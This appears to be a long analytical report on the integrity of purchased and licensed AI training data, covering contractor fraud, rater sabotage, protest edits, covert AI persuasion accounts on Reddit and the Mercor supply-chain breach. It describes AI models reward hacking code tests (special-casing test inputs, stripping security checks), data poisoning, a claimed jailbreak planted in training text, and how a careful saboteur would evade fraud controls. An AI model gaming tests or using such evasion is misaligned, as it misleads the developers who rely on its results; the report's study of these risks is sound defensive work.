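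A contractor who writes training examples may be able to do more harm than one who rates answers. A written example gives the model the exact words to imitate, and on a narrow subject there may be few other examples to outweigh it. A rating conveys only which answer is better, and many people judge similar answers, so Cox's anonymous saboteur reasonably doubted that one rater among hundreds could do much harm.

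Developers may also train on far more than 10,000 examples. If the attacker must alter a fixed share of the set, a set of a million would need 2,500 altered examples, the work of 100 contractors writing 25 each. If the number needed stays the same whatever the size of the set, one contractor would still be enough. Chaudhari and colleagues varied the number of altered examples in a set of 10,000, so their results don't show whether the share or the number matters.

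## The case that fraud and careless work are the larger problem

The people reporters have caught cheating data vendors mostly wanted money. Victor, who rented a Canadian's Outlier account, wanted wages, and North Korea's remote workers mainly want the salary. Any contractor can earn the same pay for less effort by submitting poor work that still passes review, whereas hardly anyone profits from deliberately making a model worse. Most bad data therefore probably comes from fraud and carelessness, and proponents of this view think buyers should spend most of their checking budget on those problems.

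### Contractors who ask a chatbot

Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said vendors had dismissed people for using AI to do the work. One said using AI was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off", and that reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Another contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of the work. This person said they needed "a little boost" and found no joy in the job, but expressed no wish to harm the model.

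Some of these contractors check whether ChatGPT flatters its users. If a rater has ChatGPT answer that question, OpenAI pays for a human opinion but gets the model's rating of its own behavior.

Cox also obtained the rules for reviewers. The rules ban AI detectors such as GPTZero as unreliable, and reviewers may not use AI even for translation or to correct the grammar of their comments. They must judge the overall pattern of someone's work, not a single clue such as a repeated word or a style of punctuation. They must also keep their reasons from the person they suspect, who could otherwise learn to hide the signs. This makes it harder for honest contractors to answer an accusation.

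Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Mercor had already acknowledged the problem to the Wall Street Journal, according to *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026). A spokeswoman said that some contractors had used AI to rate the answers of other AI models, but neither of the company's statements included a number.

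### Measuring the habit

Researchers have tried to measure AI use among crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words, for a dollar each, and recorded what the workers typed and pasted (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*).

GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained a detector for this one task. They trained it on summaries people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and on new ones from ChatGPT. In tests the detector was right at least 97 per cent of the time. It classified between 33 and 46 per cent of the workers' 46 summaries as AI-made, depending on the confidence threshold. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be as low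 as 20 per cent or as high as 61.

A month later the team repeated the task on Prolific, a platform for academic research. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to different instructions and obstacles. AI use was 27.6 per cent among workers who received neither. It fell to 15.9 per cent when the researchers asked workers directly not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image, which they could not copy as text.

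The most recent measurement is in *A Penny for Your Prompts* by Xu and Malkin (2026), who surveyed people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They counted respondents who admitted using AI, copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, or pasted something for every written answer.

| Date | Platform | Task | People | Estimated AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Medical summary | 44 | 33–46% | Veselovsky and colleagues |
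| July 2023 | Prolific | Medical summary | 168 | 33–35% | Veselovsky and colleagues |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Five-minute survey | 50 | 8% | Xu and Malkin |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Five-minute survey | 49 | 83.7% | Xu and Malkin |

The lower figure for Prolific in 2025 may reflect an easier task rather than a fall in AI use, since giving opinions about drones takes less effort than summarising a medical paper. The Mechanical Turk figure may reflect organised groups as much as individual habits, since about 41 per cent of those respondents had closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm who had used AI.

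None of these workers were vendors' contractors. Companies like Mercor interview their contractors, bind them by contract and monitor them, so a vendor's rate is probably closer to Prolific's than to Mechanical Turk's, though that is a guess. But even 8 per cent of ten thousand contractors would be 800 people.

### Spam in work for Google

The best-documented case of large-scale fraud involves Scale AI's work for Google. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarised a 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents about a programme called Bulba Experts. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with experts in the relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors filled it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot.

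Former contractors told Inc. that Scale often paid for this work. Some people Scale caught came back by disguising their location. Supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, the kind of detector that OpenAI's reviewers may no longer use. Staff also received memos with instructions to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan and Venezuela. A ban like this removes honest workers along with spammers, and may encourage the trade in foreign accounts that AlgorithmWatch found among Kenyan workers.

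Scale said Inc.'s account was full of inaccuracies. A spokesperson said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be partly true, because a vendor can pay for a bad answer and still delete it before delivery. The two sides dispute how much spam reached Google, but neither gave a figure.

Sometimes the customer's own instructions lead to careless work. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* described a December 2024 change at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose contractors rate answers from Google's Gemini models. Raters had been free to skip questions far outside their expertise. According to guidance that TechCrunch saw, Google had the firm tell them to stop skipping such questions, rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge. One contractor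 objected that skipping was meant to pass the question to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. If so, poor ratings would have distorted Google's assessment of Gemini without directly changing the model. A developer that used the same ratings as preference data would have trained its model on them.

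### Why random mistakes partly cancel

Suppose a developer shows many raters the same two answers, one short and accurate, the other long and padded. Of the raters who do the job properly, 70 per cent prefer the short one. The rest of the workforce does something else. The share of all ratings that favour the short answer is then

(1 − *f*) × 0.7 + *f* × *q*

where *f* is the fraction of raters not doing the job and *q* is the chance that one of them picks the short answer. For people who click at random, *q* is 0.5. For people who all consult the same chatbot, *q* depends on the chatbot's taste. If it has a strong liking for long answers, *q* might be 0.1. For saboteurs who always choose the worse answer, *q* is 0.

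| What the other raters do | Ratings for the short answer if they are a tenth of raters | If they are a third |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 68% | 63% |
| Ask the same chatbot | 64% | 50% |
| Always pick the worse answer | 63% | 47% |

Random clicking shrinks the majority but does not, on average, reverse it as long as some raters are honest. It still costs the buyer money, because if a third of raters choose at random, the buyer needs more than twice as many ratings to be equally confident about which answer honest raters prefer.

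Raters who use the same chatbot are more like the saboteurs, because their mistakes all favor the same answer. In this example they produce a tie once they make up a third of the raters, which is about the share of workers that Veselovsky and colleagues estimated were using AI in 2023. The example assumes that the chatbot's preference differs from that of honest raters. If the two match, using the same chatbot does little harm, and the buyer has mainly paid a person for something a machine could have supplied more cheaply.

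There is good evidence that AI answers are more alike than human ones. In a study on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues gave AI-made summaries a similarity score of 45.6, against 27.1 for human ones. When Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, six of them Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 people named a scientist. The groups also differed when asked how drone operators should handle their data: 29.6 per cent of apparently human respondents wanted it deleted, compared with 11.1 per cent of suspected AI users. A model trained on the AI-written answers would underestimate how much people care about deletion.

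The AI answers weren't always worse. The AI-made summaries on Prolific kept 40 per cent of the abstracts' key terms, while the human ones kept 31 per cent. A reviewer who looked only at quality might prefer the AI summaries, and the loss of variety is easy to miss when reading answers one at a time.

Even random mistakes average out only across many ratings of similar answers, and a specialised subject may have just a handful of raters. Averaging helps even less with a careless written example on such a subject, since there may be no others to outweigh it.

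Some vendors conflate fraud with poisoning. *Why AI Training Data Integrity Is the Cybersecurity Blind Spot* (2026), a promotional article about the vendor Welo Data, argues that fabricated judgements "basically poison the model" and cites the experiment with 250 poisoned documents as evidence. But every poisoned document in that experiment was designed to train the same behaviour, whereas ratings invented independently by 250 contractors would not train the model towards any shared behaviour.

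### Graders that reward the wrong thing

Mistakes in a training environment don't cancel out either, because the grader repeats the same mistake on every attempt. If the tests have a gap, the model may eventually happen on a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, and training will then reinforce it. This is called reward hacking. A hurried engineer at a vendor can cause it unintentionally by writing too few tests.

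Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often such gaps occur in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, each with tests and the engineers' original repair. Rajan showed Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, the bug report, the tests and part of the repair, and asked for code changes that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each change and counted only those that behaved differently from the original repair. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4 per cent. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8 per cent, averaged over three runs. An environment may therefore become too weak as models improve.

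Wrong repairs had also reached training data. Researchers fine-tuned a coding model on worked examples from the public SWE-smith collection, which they had kept because the repairs passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of these examples. In 19.4 per cent, the repaired program gave a different result from the correct one on a case that the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. An AI reviewer judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong, and the figure ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent depending on how Rajan combined its verdicts with those of a second AI reviewer. No person checked the AI reviewers' labels.

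One of the wrong repairs treated the test's exact input as a special case. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. A third removed security checks from a login service, including the requirement for an encrypted connection. This insecure code got into a training set because a test was too weak to reject it, whereas Chaudhari and colleagues planted examples of insecure code on purpose to teach it to a model.

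Rajan does not claim that these examples made the fine-tuned model worse, but cites research in which models that learned reward hacking in production coding environments went on to misbehave more broadly. Production environments are those a developer uses to train its real models, whether it built or bought them.

Everything Rajan examined is free and public. The main evidence on purchased environments is ChinaTalk's mention of buggy applications and rubrics that rewarded incorrect behaviour, but it gives no rate for these faults. Purchased environments may be better because paying customers can demand repairs, or worse because few outsiders see them.

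Developers can find many of these faults themselves, since they can run an environment repeatedly. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model in 147 environments and making 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one training run, for faults that included leaked answers and broken tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes using AI agents to look for ways to cheat before training starts, then auditing the model's attempts during training. The developers gave confirmed cheating a score of zero, and it stayed below 2 per cent of attempts. That figure covers only the cheating they recognised, but it suggests that a buyer willing to do the work can manage carelessness in environments.

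### What fraud controls miss

Vendors design their controls to catch people who want to save effort. Monitoring software shows whether a contractor is working, and reviewers look for text that reads like a chatbot's. Welo Data says its system looks for account sharing and coordinated manipulation by monitoring about 130 features of each session, such as timing and whether a person behaves consistently from one session to the next. The company's article promotes its own product and gives no detection rate.

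A careful saboteur would pass most of these checks by using their own account, taking the full time allowed, writing every word themselves and following the instructions on every subject but one. A reviewer using OpenAI's list of warning signs would have little reason to flag one of Chaudhari and colleagues' altered poems or product summaries.

The checks work as well as they do partly because lazy people seldom try hard to hide. In the drone survey, two human raters picked out suspected AI users fairly well, but Xu and Malkin attribute this mostly to a lack of evasion and expect the method to work only "for the moment". When the researchers disabled copying and pasting for one group on Mechanical Turk, 13.7 per cent of responses arrived without any typing data, which suggests that those people had switched off the monitoring code. Speed was also an unreliable sign. OpenAI's reviewers treat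 very fast work as suspicious, but suspected AI users in the survey took longer than others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although the difference could have been chance.

Controls against fraud still give some protection against tampering. Detecting shared accounts would stop an attacker who rents one. If the vendor compared ratings, Cox's contractor who sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose would probably stand out. Removing people who click at random also makes the remaining disagreements easier to interpret.

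However, the number of known fraud cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare. Fraud leaves traces such as pasted text and identical phrasing, and vendors look for them every day. Careful tampering leaves fewer traces, and vendors may record it as something else. If a vendor has 800 contractors secretly using chatbots and one saboteur, a reviewer who notices something odd in the saboteur's work will reasonably assume laziness. The vendor will dismiss the saboteur for poor work without asking whether the errors consistently favored a particular result. Mercor told Cox that it removes such people from the project immediately, but it did not say what happens to the ratings they have already submitted.

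## Whether sellers control the content they sell

Contractors who write and rate for a vendor have signed a contract with it, but people who post on a forum have only accepted its terms of use and have promised nothing to the AI developers that later license their posts. A licence gives the developer permission to use the content and may include the licensor's warranty of where it came from, but it can't oblige the authors to write honestly or to leave old text alone. It therefore protects integrity only if the licensor knows what its authors have done and can undo it.

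### Protest edits on Stack Overflow

In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, agreed to supply its archive to OpenAI. Stack Overflow's announcement promised "vetted, trusted, and accurate data" from more than 59 million questions and answers. Volunteers had written them, and some objected.

*Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) follows the site's discussions of AI from April 2023 to July 2025 and describes contributors who altered or deleted their own posts in protest. One removed 1,192 characters from a post, and another typed a long row of the letter h. The company's chief executive put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. If 300 people had each defaced 100 posts, they would have damaged about 0.05 per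 cent of the archive, and an ordinary gibberish filter would probably have caught much of the damage.

ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* describes a user who replaced their highest-rated answers with a protest message. Stack Overflow reversed the edits within an hour and suspended the account for seven days. A volunteer moderator at Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, wrote under the name yagmoth555 that staff had asked for 30-day suspensions without warning, because restoring posts takes a long time when many people deface them at once.

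Stack Overflow could restore the old text because its terms make every contribution "perpetually and irrevocably licensed" to the company. The terms did not prevent anyone from changing the text, so the company could only notice changes and reverse them. Scholtz and colleagues found that rollbacks, in which a moderator returns a post to an earlier version, spiked after the OpenAI announcement, but they say only that the spike "could indicate" the effect of the protest. Rollbacks count only the changes that somebody noticed, and these protesters wanted people to notice, so a single plausible change to a seldom-read answer would not show up as a spike.

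An earlier dispute may matter more to a buyer. In June 2023 the company overturned a ban on AI-generated answers, which had been the most popular decision ever posted on the network's discussion site. In response, 125 moderators signed a strike letter and stopped closing bad questions and handling complaints until August. Scholtz and colleagues show that fewer questions were closed and the backlog grew. For those two months the site had looser rules on machine-written answers and fewer people checking them. A buyer could sensibly check posts from that summer more closely, but would need to know about the strike.

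### Covert accounts on Reddit

Reddit licenses its posts to OpenAI and Google. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, told its 3.8 million members that they had been part of an experiment. Researchers from the University of Zurich had spent months posting AI-written comments there without saying so, to test whether the comments changed people's minds.

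Ho (2025) reported that researchers used 34 accounts in an AI persuasion experiment on Reddit. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 kept posting, and the experiment produced about 1,700 comments in all. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes some of the comments. The accounts posed as a survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

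Reddit's systems therefore caught about six accounts in ten but apparently did not reveal that a single group ran them all. The company said it did not know the experiment was happening, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The moderators found out because the researchers wrote to tell them, which a group with worse intentions would not have done.

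The researchers were trying to persuade people rather than change a model, and the reporting doesn't trace any of their comments into a training set. But AI developers do use this forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) mentions that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on content from it. The false identities also undermine what a buyer pays for. When Reddit and OpenAI announced their deal, Reddit's chief executive called the site an archive of "authentic" human conversation in a statement that OpenAI published, and an invented memory of abuse doesn't fit that description.

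Other people post on Reddit specifically to influence AI. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported in June 2026 that moderators of a forum on biohacking (do-it-yourself health experiments) say sellers of peptides and hormone treatments have been covertly posting there so that chatbots will pick the posts up. The sellers are probably mainly targeting chatbots that read web pages while answering, but the same posts can also end up in training data.

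Reddit removes around 100,000 accounts a day and may ask the owner of a suspicious account to prove that a person is behind it, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that its systems also catch roughly 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and cancel close to two million fake votes. Reddit's figures count what it removed, so a buyer can't use them to work out how much is left. A rise could mean better detection or more spam.

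Reddit also reports a 20 per cent fall in users' exposure to spam, which Engadget describes as a change from the previous quarter and Social Media Today as a change from the previous year. Exposure measures what people see, so a spam post that nobody reads hardly affects it, yet that post takes up as much room in a training set as a popular one of the same length. A buyer could keep only posts with many votes, but then the fake votes would affect which posts it keeps.

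### Stock pictures and journal articles

Adobe had far more control over its archive than Reddit has. It owns Adobe Stock, a library of hundreds of millions of licensed images, and used it to train an image generator, Firefly. Adobe marketed Firefly as a "commercially safe" alternative to Midjourney, a rival trained on images scraped from the internet. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* (2024) then reported that Firefly had been trained partly on AI-generated images, including some made with Midjourney.

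The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* explains that the Midjourney images used to train Adobe's Firefly came from Adobe Stock. Contributors had uploaded them alongside ordinary photographs. Adobe put their share of the training images at 5 per cent and paid bonuses to the people who had submitted them, according to Shibu's *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney*. Some employees had objected from the early stages of the project. Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training* quotes Adobe's defence that every image submitted to the library, including the AI-made ones, goes through moderation.

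Nobody seems to have tricked Adobe. MarketBeat's *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Reportedly Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* (2024) reported that contributors had to mark AI-made images but did not have to name the generator. The label let Adobe count these images and would have let it exclude them. This is a real advantage of owning the library, since most pictures crawled from the web have no such label. However, the 5 per cent presumably covers only the images that contributors declared. Because Adobe didn't ask for the name of the generator, it had no simple way of telling which images came from a model trained on scraped pictures, and a licence from the contributor gives little information about what went into the contributor's tool.

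Academic publishers likewise control the files on their systems but did not do the research. Paper mills, businesses that fabricate studies and sell authorship, get articles into journals through normal submission and review. If the publisher later discovers the fraud, it retracts the article, usually by attaching a notice and leaving the text in place. A buyer will have the text without the notice if it received the archive before the retraction, or if its export includes the body of each article but not its retraction status.

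This problem is easier to fix than covert comments on a forum, because retractions are public. Retraction Watch keeps a database of them, and a buyer could match a licensed archive against it before each training run. That would remove the fraud that publishers have found, but not fabricated articles that nobody has questioned, which would still carry a respected journal's name.

### The files of closed companies

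Records sold through a broker have passed through more hands than a forum post or a journal article. SimpleClosure, which winds up failed start-ups, sells their records through a platform called Asset Hub. According to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email*, the records include Slack messages and descriptions of how staff did their work. Roots, one of the simulated workplaces on sale to AI developers, is a mock holding company in which AI agents practise financial services work and manage complicated calendars.

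SimpleClosure probably knows more about its sellers than most brokers do. It handles a closing company's payroll, taxes and settlements with investors, so it can confirm that the company existed and who ran it. It could compare the names in a Slack archive with the payroll, and the message dates with employment dates. Index.vn's *Bankrupt startups sell Slack messages and internal emails to train AI* notes that SimpleClosure also helps decide which records the company can sell.

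The broker knows much less about individual records. An employee may have pasted in a customer's document, a chatbot's answer or code from a previous job. An administrator may have deleted a dispute before exporting the archive. Some files may have come from another firm that the start-up bought. The founders choose what to hand over, and they want a good price. SimpleClosure's chief executive, Dori Yona, told Forbes that AI companies' demand for real-world data felt like a "gold rush" (quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*). Hypothetically, a founder with a small archive could commit fraud by having a chatbot write a few thousand more messages, and the broker would have to look for this.

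Source code offers better evidence of its own history than chat messages do. Most programmers store code in Git, which identifies each saved version by a checksum that also covers the previous version's identifier. Changing a file in an old version therefore changes every later identifier. If an outside service or a former employee still has a copy, a buyer can check whether its history matches the seller's by comparing the latest identifier in each. Without an outside copy, the check is weak, because the repository's owner can rewrite the whole history and generate new identifiers that are consistent with each other.

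### Snapshots and live feeds

A closed company's records are a copy made on one date, which nobody at the source can change afterwards. With a live feed, the buyer keeps receiving new posts and later edits. Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI uses a subscription service that provides continuous access to the site's public data. Reddit's chief executive likewise advertised the site's conversations as "always up to date".

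The protest edits could not affect a buyer who had copied Stack Overflow in April 2024. yagmoth555 made this point to discourage the protesters, since the company had already published bulk copies of its data and the Internet Archive held most of the answers. But a buyer with a feed could have received the defaced versions. If the buyer collects each answer once a day, an edit that lasts an hour has about a 4 per cent chance of being collected. An edit that lasts a week is certain to be collected, and if it overwrites the old version, the buyer also loses the good text.

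Developers train on fixed files, so a buyer with a feed still has to save a copy before each run. The buyer can protect that copy by keeping every version and holding back any text that has changed in, for example, the past 30 days. This delay would have kept out nearly all the vandalism on Stack Overflow that moderators reversed, but not the Zurich comments, some of which had been up for about two months when the moderators revealed them.

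Snapshots have the opposite weakness, because they preserve bad content that the source has since removed. One taken from r/changemyview in March 2025 would still contain the comments from invented survivors and counsellors, and a journal archive bought that month would lack every later retraction. A feed can deliver these corrections if it reports deletions as well as additions. Many buyers would be best off with a dated snapshot and a running list of what the licensor has since removed or changed.

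### What the licensor knows and the crawler doesn't

Defenders of licensing can point out that in all these cases somebody at the source was able to act. Moderators restored the Stack Overflow answers, Reddit hid most of the Zurich accounts, and Adobe could count its AI images. Someone who only downloads public pages could not have done any of this. Social Media Today reports that Reddit examines signals from the moment someone creates an account. Those signals never appear on a web page. The gap between what Reddit and outsiders can see may be widening, since Reddit lets users hide their posting history. Reddit's chief executive has admitted that it has become harder to tell automated posts from human ones, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*, and outsiders have less information than he does.

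Crawlers also get much of the benefit of a platform's moderation without a licence. When Reddit hides an account or a moderator restores an answer, the public page changes too, and the next crawl picks up the cleaned version. Stack Overflow's edit history is also public, and Scholtz and colleagues counted the rollbacks with a query tool that anyone can use. A licence improves integrity only if it gives the buyer information that the public page doesn't show, or corrections to text the buyer already holds.

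| Information | What a crawler usually gets | What the buyer would need from the licensor |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | The current version | Earlier versions, with the time and a code for the editor |
| Accounts | A username | A risk rating, and a list of accounts suspended later |
| Removed posts | Nothing, or an old copy with no warning | A notice for each post already delivered |
| Votes | The total on the day | Totals without the votes the platform has cancelled |
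| Machine-made content | A label, if the site displays one | The contributor's own declaration, in the delivered file |

Licensors have reasons to hold some of this back. Raw account data includes internet addresses and other personal details, and a platform that shares its risk ratings widely may reveal to spammers how it detects them. Replacing names with codes would solve most of the privacy problem. The list of accounts suspended later is probably the easiest item in the table to supply and the most useful, because it lets a buyer remove a covert campaign months after delivery. If OpenAI had bought r/changemyview posts in early 2025, it could have used such a list to identify the 34 accounts to delete.

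### Comparing two copies of the same source

These cases show that a licensed source can contain altered and machine-made content, but they don't show whether it contains more or less than a crawl. A researcher could test this by drawing random posts from the licensed and crawled copies of one forum for the same months and measuring how many in each sample are machine-made.

AI detectors make mistakes, but a researcher can correct for them when comparing the crawled and licensed copies if the detector's error rates are the same on both. If 10 per cent of the crawled posts and 5 per cent of the licensed ones are machine-made, a detector that recognises 60 per cent of machine-made posts and wrongly flags 3 per cent of human ones would flag 8.7 per cent of the crawled posts and 5.85 per cent of the licensed ones. Dividing the measured gap of 2.85 points by 0.57, the difference between the detector's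 two rates, gives the true gap of 5 points. About 1,300 posts from each copy would usually be enough to detect a gap of that size.

The moderators published the names of the accounts used in the Zurich experiment, so a researcher could search the licensed and crawled copies of Reddit for the 1,700 comments without needing a detector. Stack Overflow's rollbacks would allow the same test for altered text, since each one marks a version that a moderator rejected and when it was live. OpenAI and Google both license Reddit's posts and could run these searches if they also hold a crawl from the same period. If the licensed copy contained as many of the comments as the crawl, a developer would be paying for legal permission and convenience, and would have to check both copies equally carefully.

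## What is known of deliberate tampering

The protesters who defaced their Stack Overflow answers in 2024 altered data that OpenAI had licensed, but they did it openly, to embarrass the company. Someone who alters data to change a model usually wants nobody to notice, so good evidence is rare. A few cases are confirmed, meaning the affected company has acknowledged them. In others, the only evidence is the word of the person who claims to have done it. The rest are hypothetical, shown only in experiments.

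### The Mercor breach

The attack on Mercor came through LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI services. LiteLLM's maintainers used a security scanner called Trivy, and they believe that hackers who had compromised it stole the credentials needed to publish LiteLLM releases. On 24 March 2026 the hackers uploaded two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The added code searched each computer it ran on for passwords, cloud access keys and similar secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

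In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its contractors dated 25 June, Mercor wrote that malware had let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded data. Mercor had already admitted the breach by 1 April, when Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, recorded it as the first confirmed disclosure by any victim of TeamPCP, the group thought to be responsible.

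It is less certain what the hackers took. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have Mercor's data, and Nolan reported that it was unclear how the gang had obtained it. The Record reported that the gang claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan gave a figure of up to four terabytes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, based on court filings and the hackers' claims. The gang published samples and began auctioning the rest. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims.

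Customers worried most that the breach had exposed their training methods. Mercor works for several competing developers, so its files could have shown how each of them selects data and instructs raters. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated. According to Benzinga, a spokesperson said the breach did not affect OpenAI's users, but the company was still reviewing whether its proprietary datasets had leaked. Anthropic made no public comment, although The Next Web listed it among the companies investigating.

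By 23 April, contractors and others had filed at least seven class actions against Mercor, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputed the claims. The first suit alleged that the breach had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud.

Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that its investigation was complete. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* summarises the findings. Mercor said the breach had exposed sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. This is compatible with the lawsuit's figure of 40,000 people, which would be less than 1 per cent of them. Mercor also said the effect on customers' data was limited because many customers have contractors work on the customers' own platforms.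 It shared each customer's findings only with that customer.

Meta has since ended its work with Mercor, citing its security review. No other large customer is known to have left. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July, and in September two of the contractors on OpenAI projects who spoke to Cox worked for Mercor. By November investors had doubled the company's valuation. A vendor can evidently survive a serious breach, which weakens the argument that vendors will keep their systems secure to protect their reputations.

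Hackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. Its staff had accidentally published a file containing a master key in May, then removed the file without cancelling the key. The hackers used the key to publish version 1.107.0, which stole credentials as the March versions had. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that the release was available for about two hours and that users downloaded it some 49,000 times. Any vendor that installed it would have faced the same danger as Mercor in March.

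### Whether anyone changed Mercor's data

The known facts of the Mercor breach all concern copying. The letter mentions only downloaded data, the hackers boasted about how much they had taken, and Meta and OpenAI responded to a possible loss of secrets. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), also describes exposed data.

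This is less reassuring than it seems. The letter was written to tell contractors what had happened to their personal information, so there was no reason to mention a changed rating in it. If investigators had found altered work, Mercor would probably have told the affected customer privately, along with its other findings.

The intruder could have altered data only if the stolen credentials allowed it. The malware collected database passwords and cloud keys, some of which can only read data while others can also change it. Mercor has not published which kind the intruder held. Work done on a customer's own platform would have been safer, because the intruder would also have needed a login to that platform to change it.

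A developer with ratings stored on Mercor's systems that week could request a second export of those delivered before 24 March and compare it line by line with the first. Any difference would be a change made after the first delivery. Ratings that contractors entered during the week would have no earlier copy. The developer could ask Mercor for daily backups and a log of every edit, but reviewers correct ratings all the time, so the log would contain many legitimate changes. Edits made outside the rating tool, or by an account that normally never edits, would be worth checking, but edits the intruder made through a reviewer's account at ordinary hours would look normal in the log.

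Buyers' own alerts may not help either. In October 2026, hackers broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to its data there, but none went off because the hackers used Fireworks' valid credentials, according to Dir.bg's *Хакери откраднаха личните данни и шофьорските книжки на близо 150 000 шофьори*. The exposed material included customers' datasets and model weights, Inc. Russia reported.

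The same breach also shows how theft can lead to alteration. The hackers obtained an access key that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks. They then used other credentials they found to publish a malicious extension under Cursor's access. The hackers who breached LiteLLM did much the same with the credentials from Trivy. In both cases the hackers altered software, which let them reach more victims. Altering training data would have brought no such immediate benefit.

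Software is also easier to check afterwards than ratings are. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared its earlier releases with the source code in its public repository and listed those that matched. A vendor's ratings seldom have an independent original to compare against, because the contractor's clicks are usually recorded only in a database that may itself have been altered.

### Workers who say they did it

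The closest thing to a first-hand account of tampering with a vendor's data comes from the contractor who told Cox of choosing the worst answers on purpose, and of feeling guilty at first about doing such work. The claim is plausible, since the sabotage required only the contractor's ordinary access, but it cannot be checked without the ratings. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, and a simple calculation supports this. If honest raters prefer the better answer 70 per cent of the time, and one rater in 300 always picks the worse one, the overall figure falls to 69.8 per cent.

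Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories in 2025, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and that the text let users get past the model's safety rules. They treat this as proof that such attacks already happen. Their source is an article Pliny co-wrote. Confirming the claim would require DeepSeek's training records, because a chatbot that searches the web can also pick up planted text while answering. Even if the claim is right, DeepSeek collected the text from the open web and did not buy it.

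In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said that its commercial models were unaffected and that online rumours of damage to thousands of processors, costing tens of millions of dollars, were seriously exaggerated. ByteDance later sued the former intern for damages.

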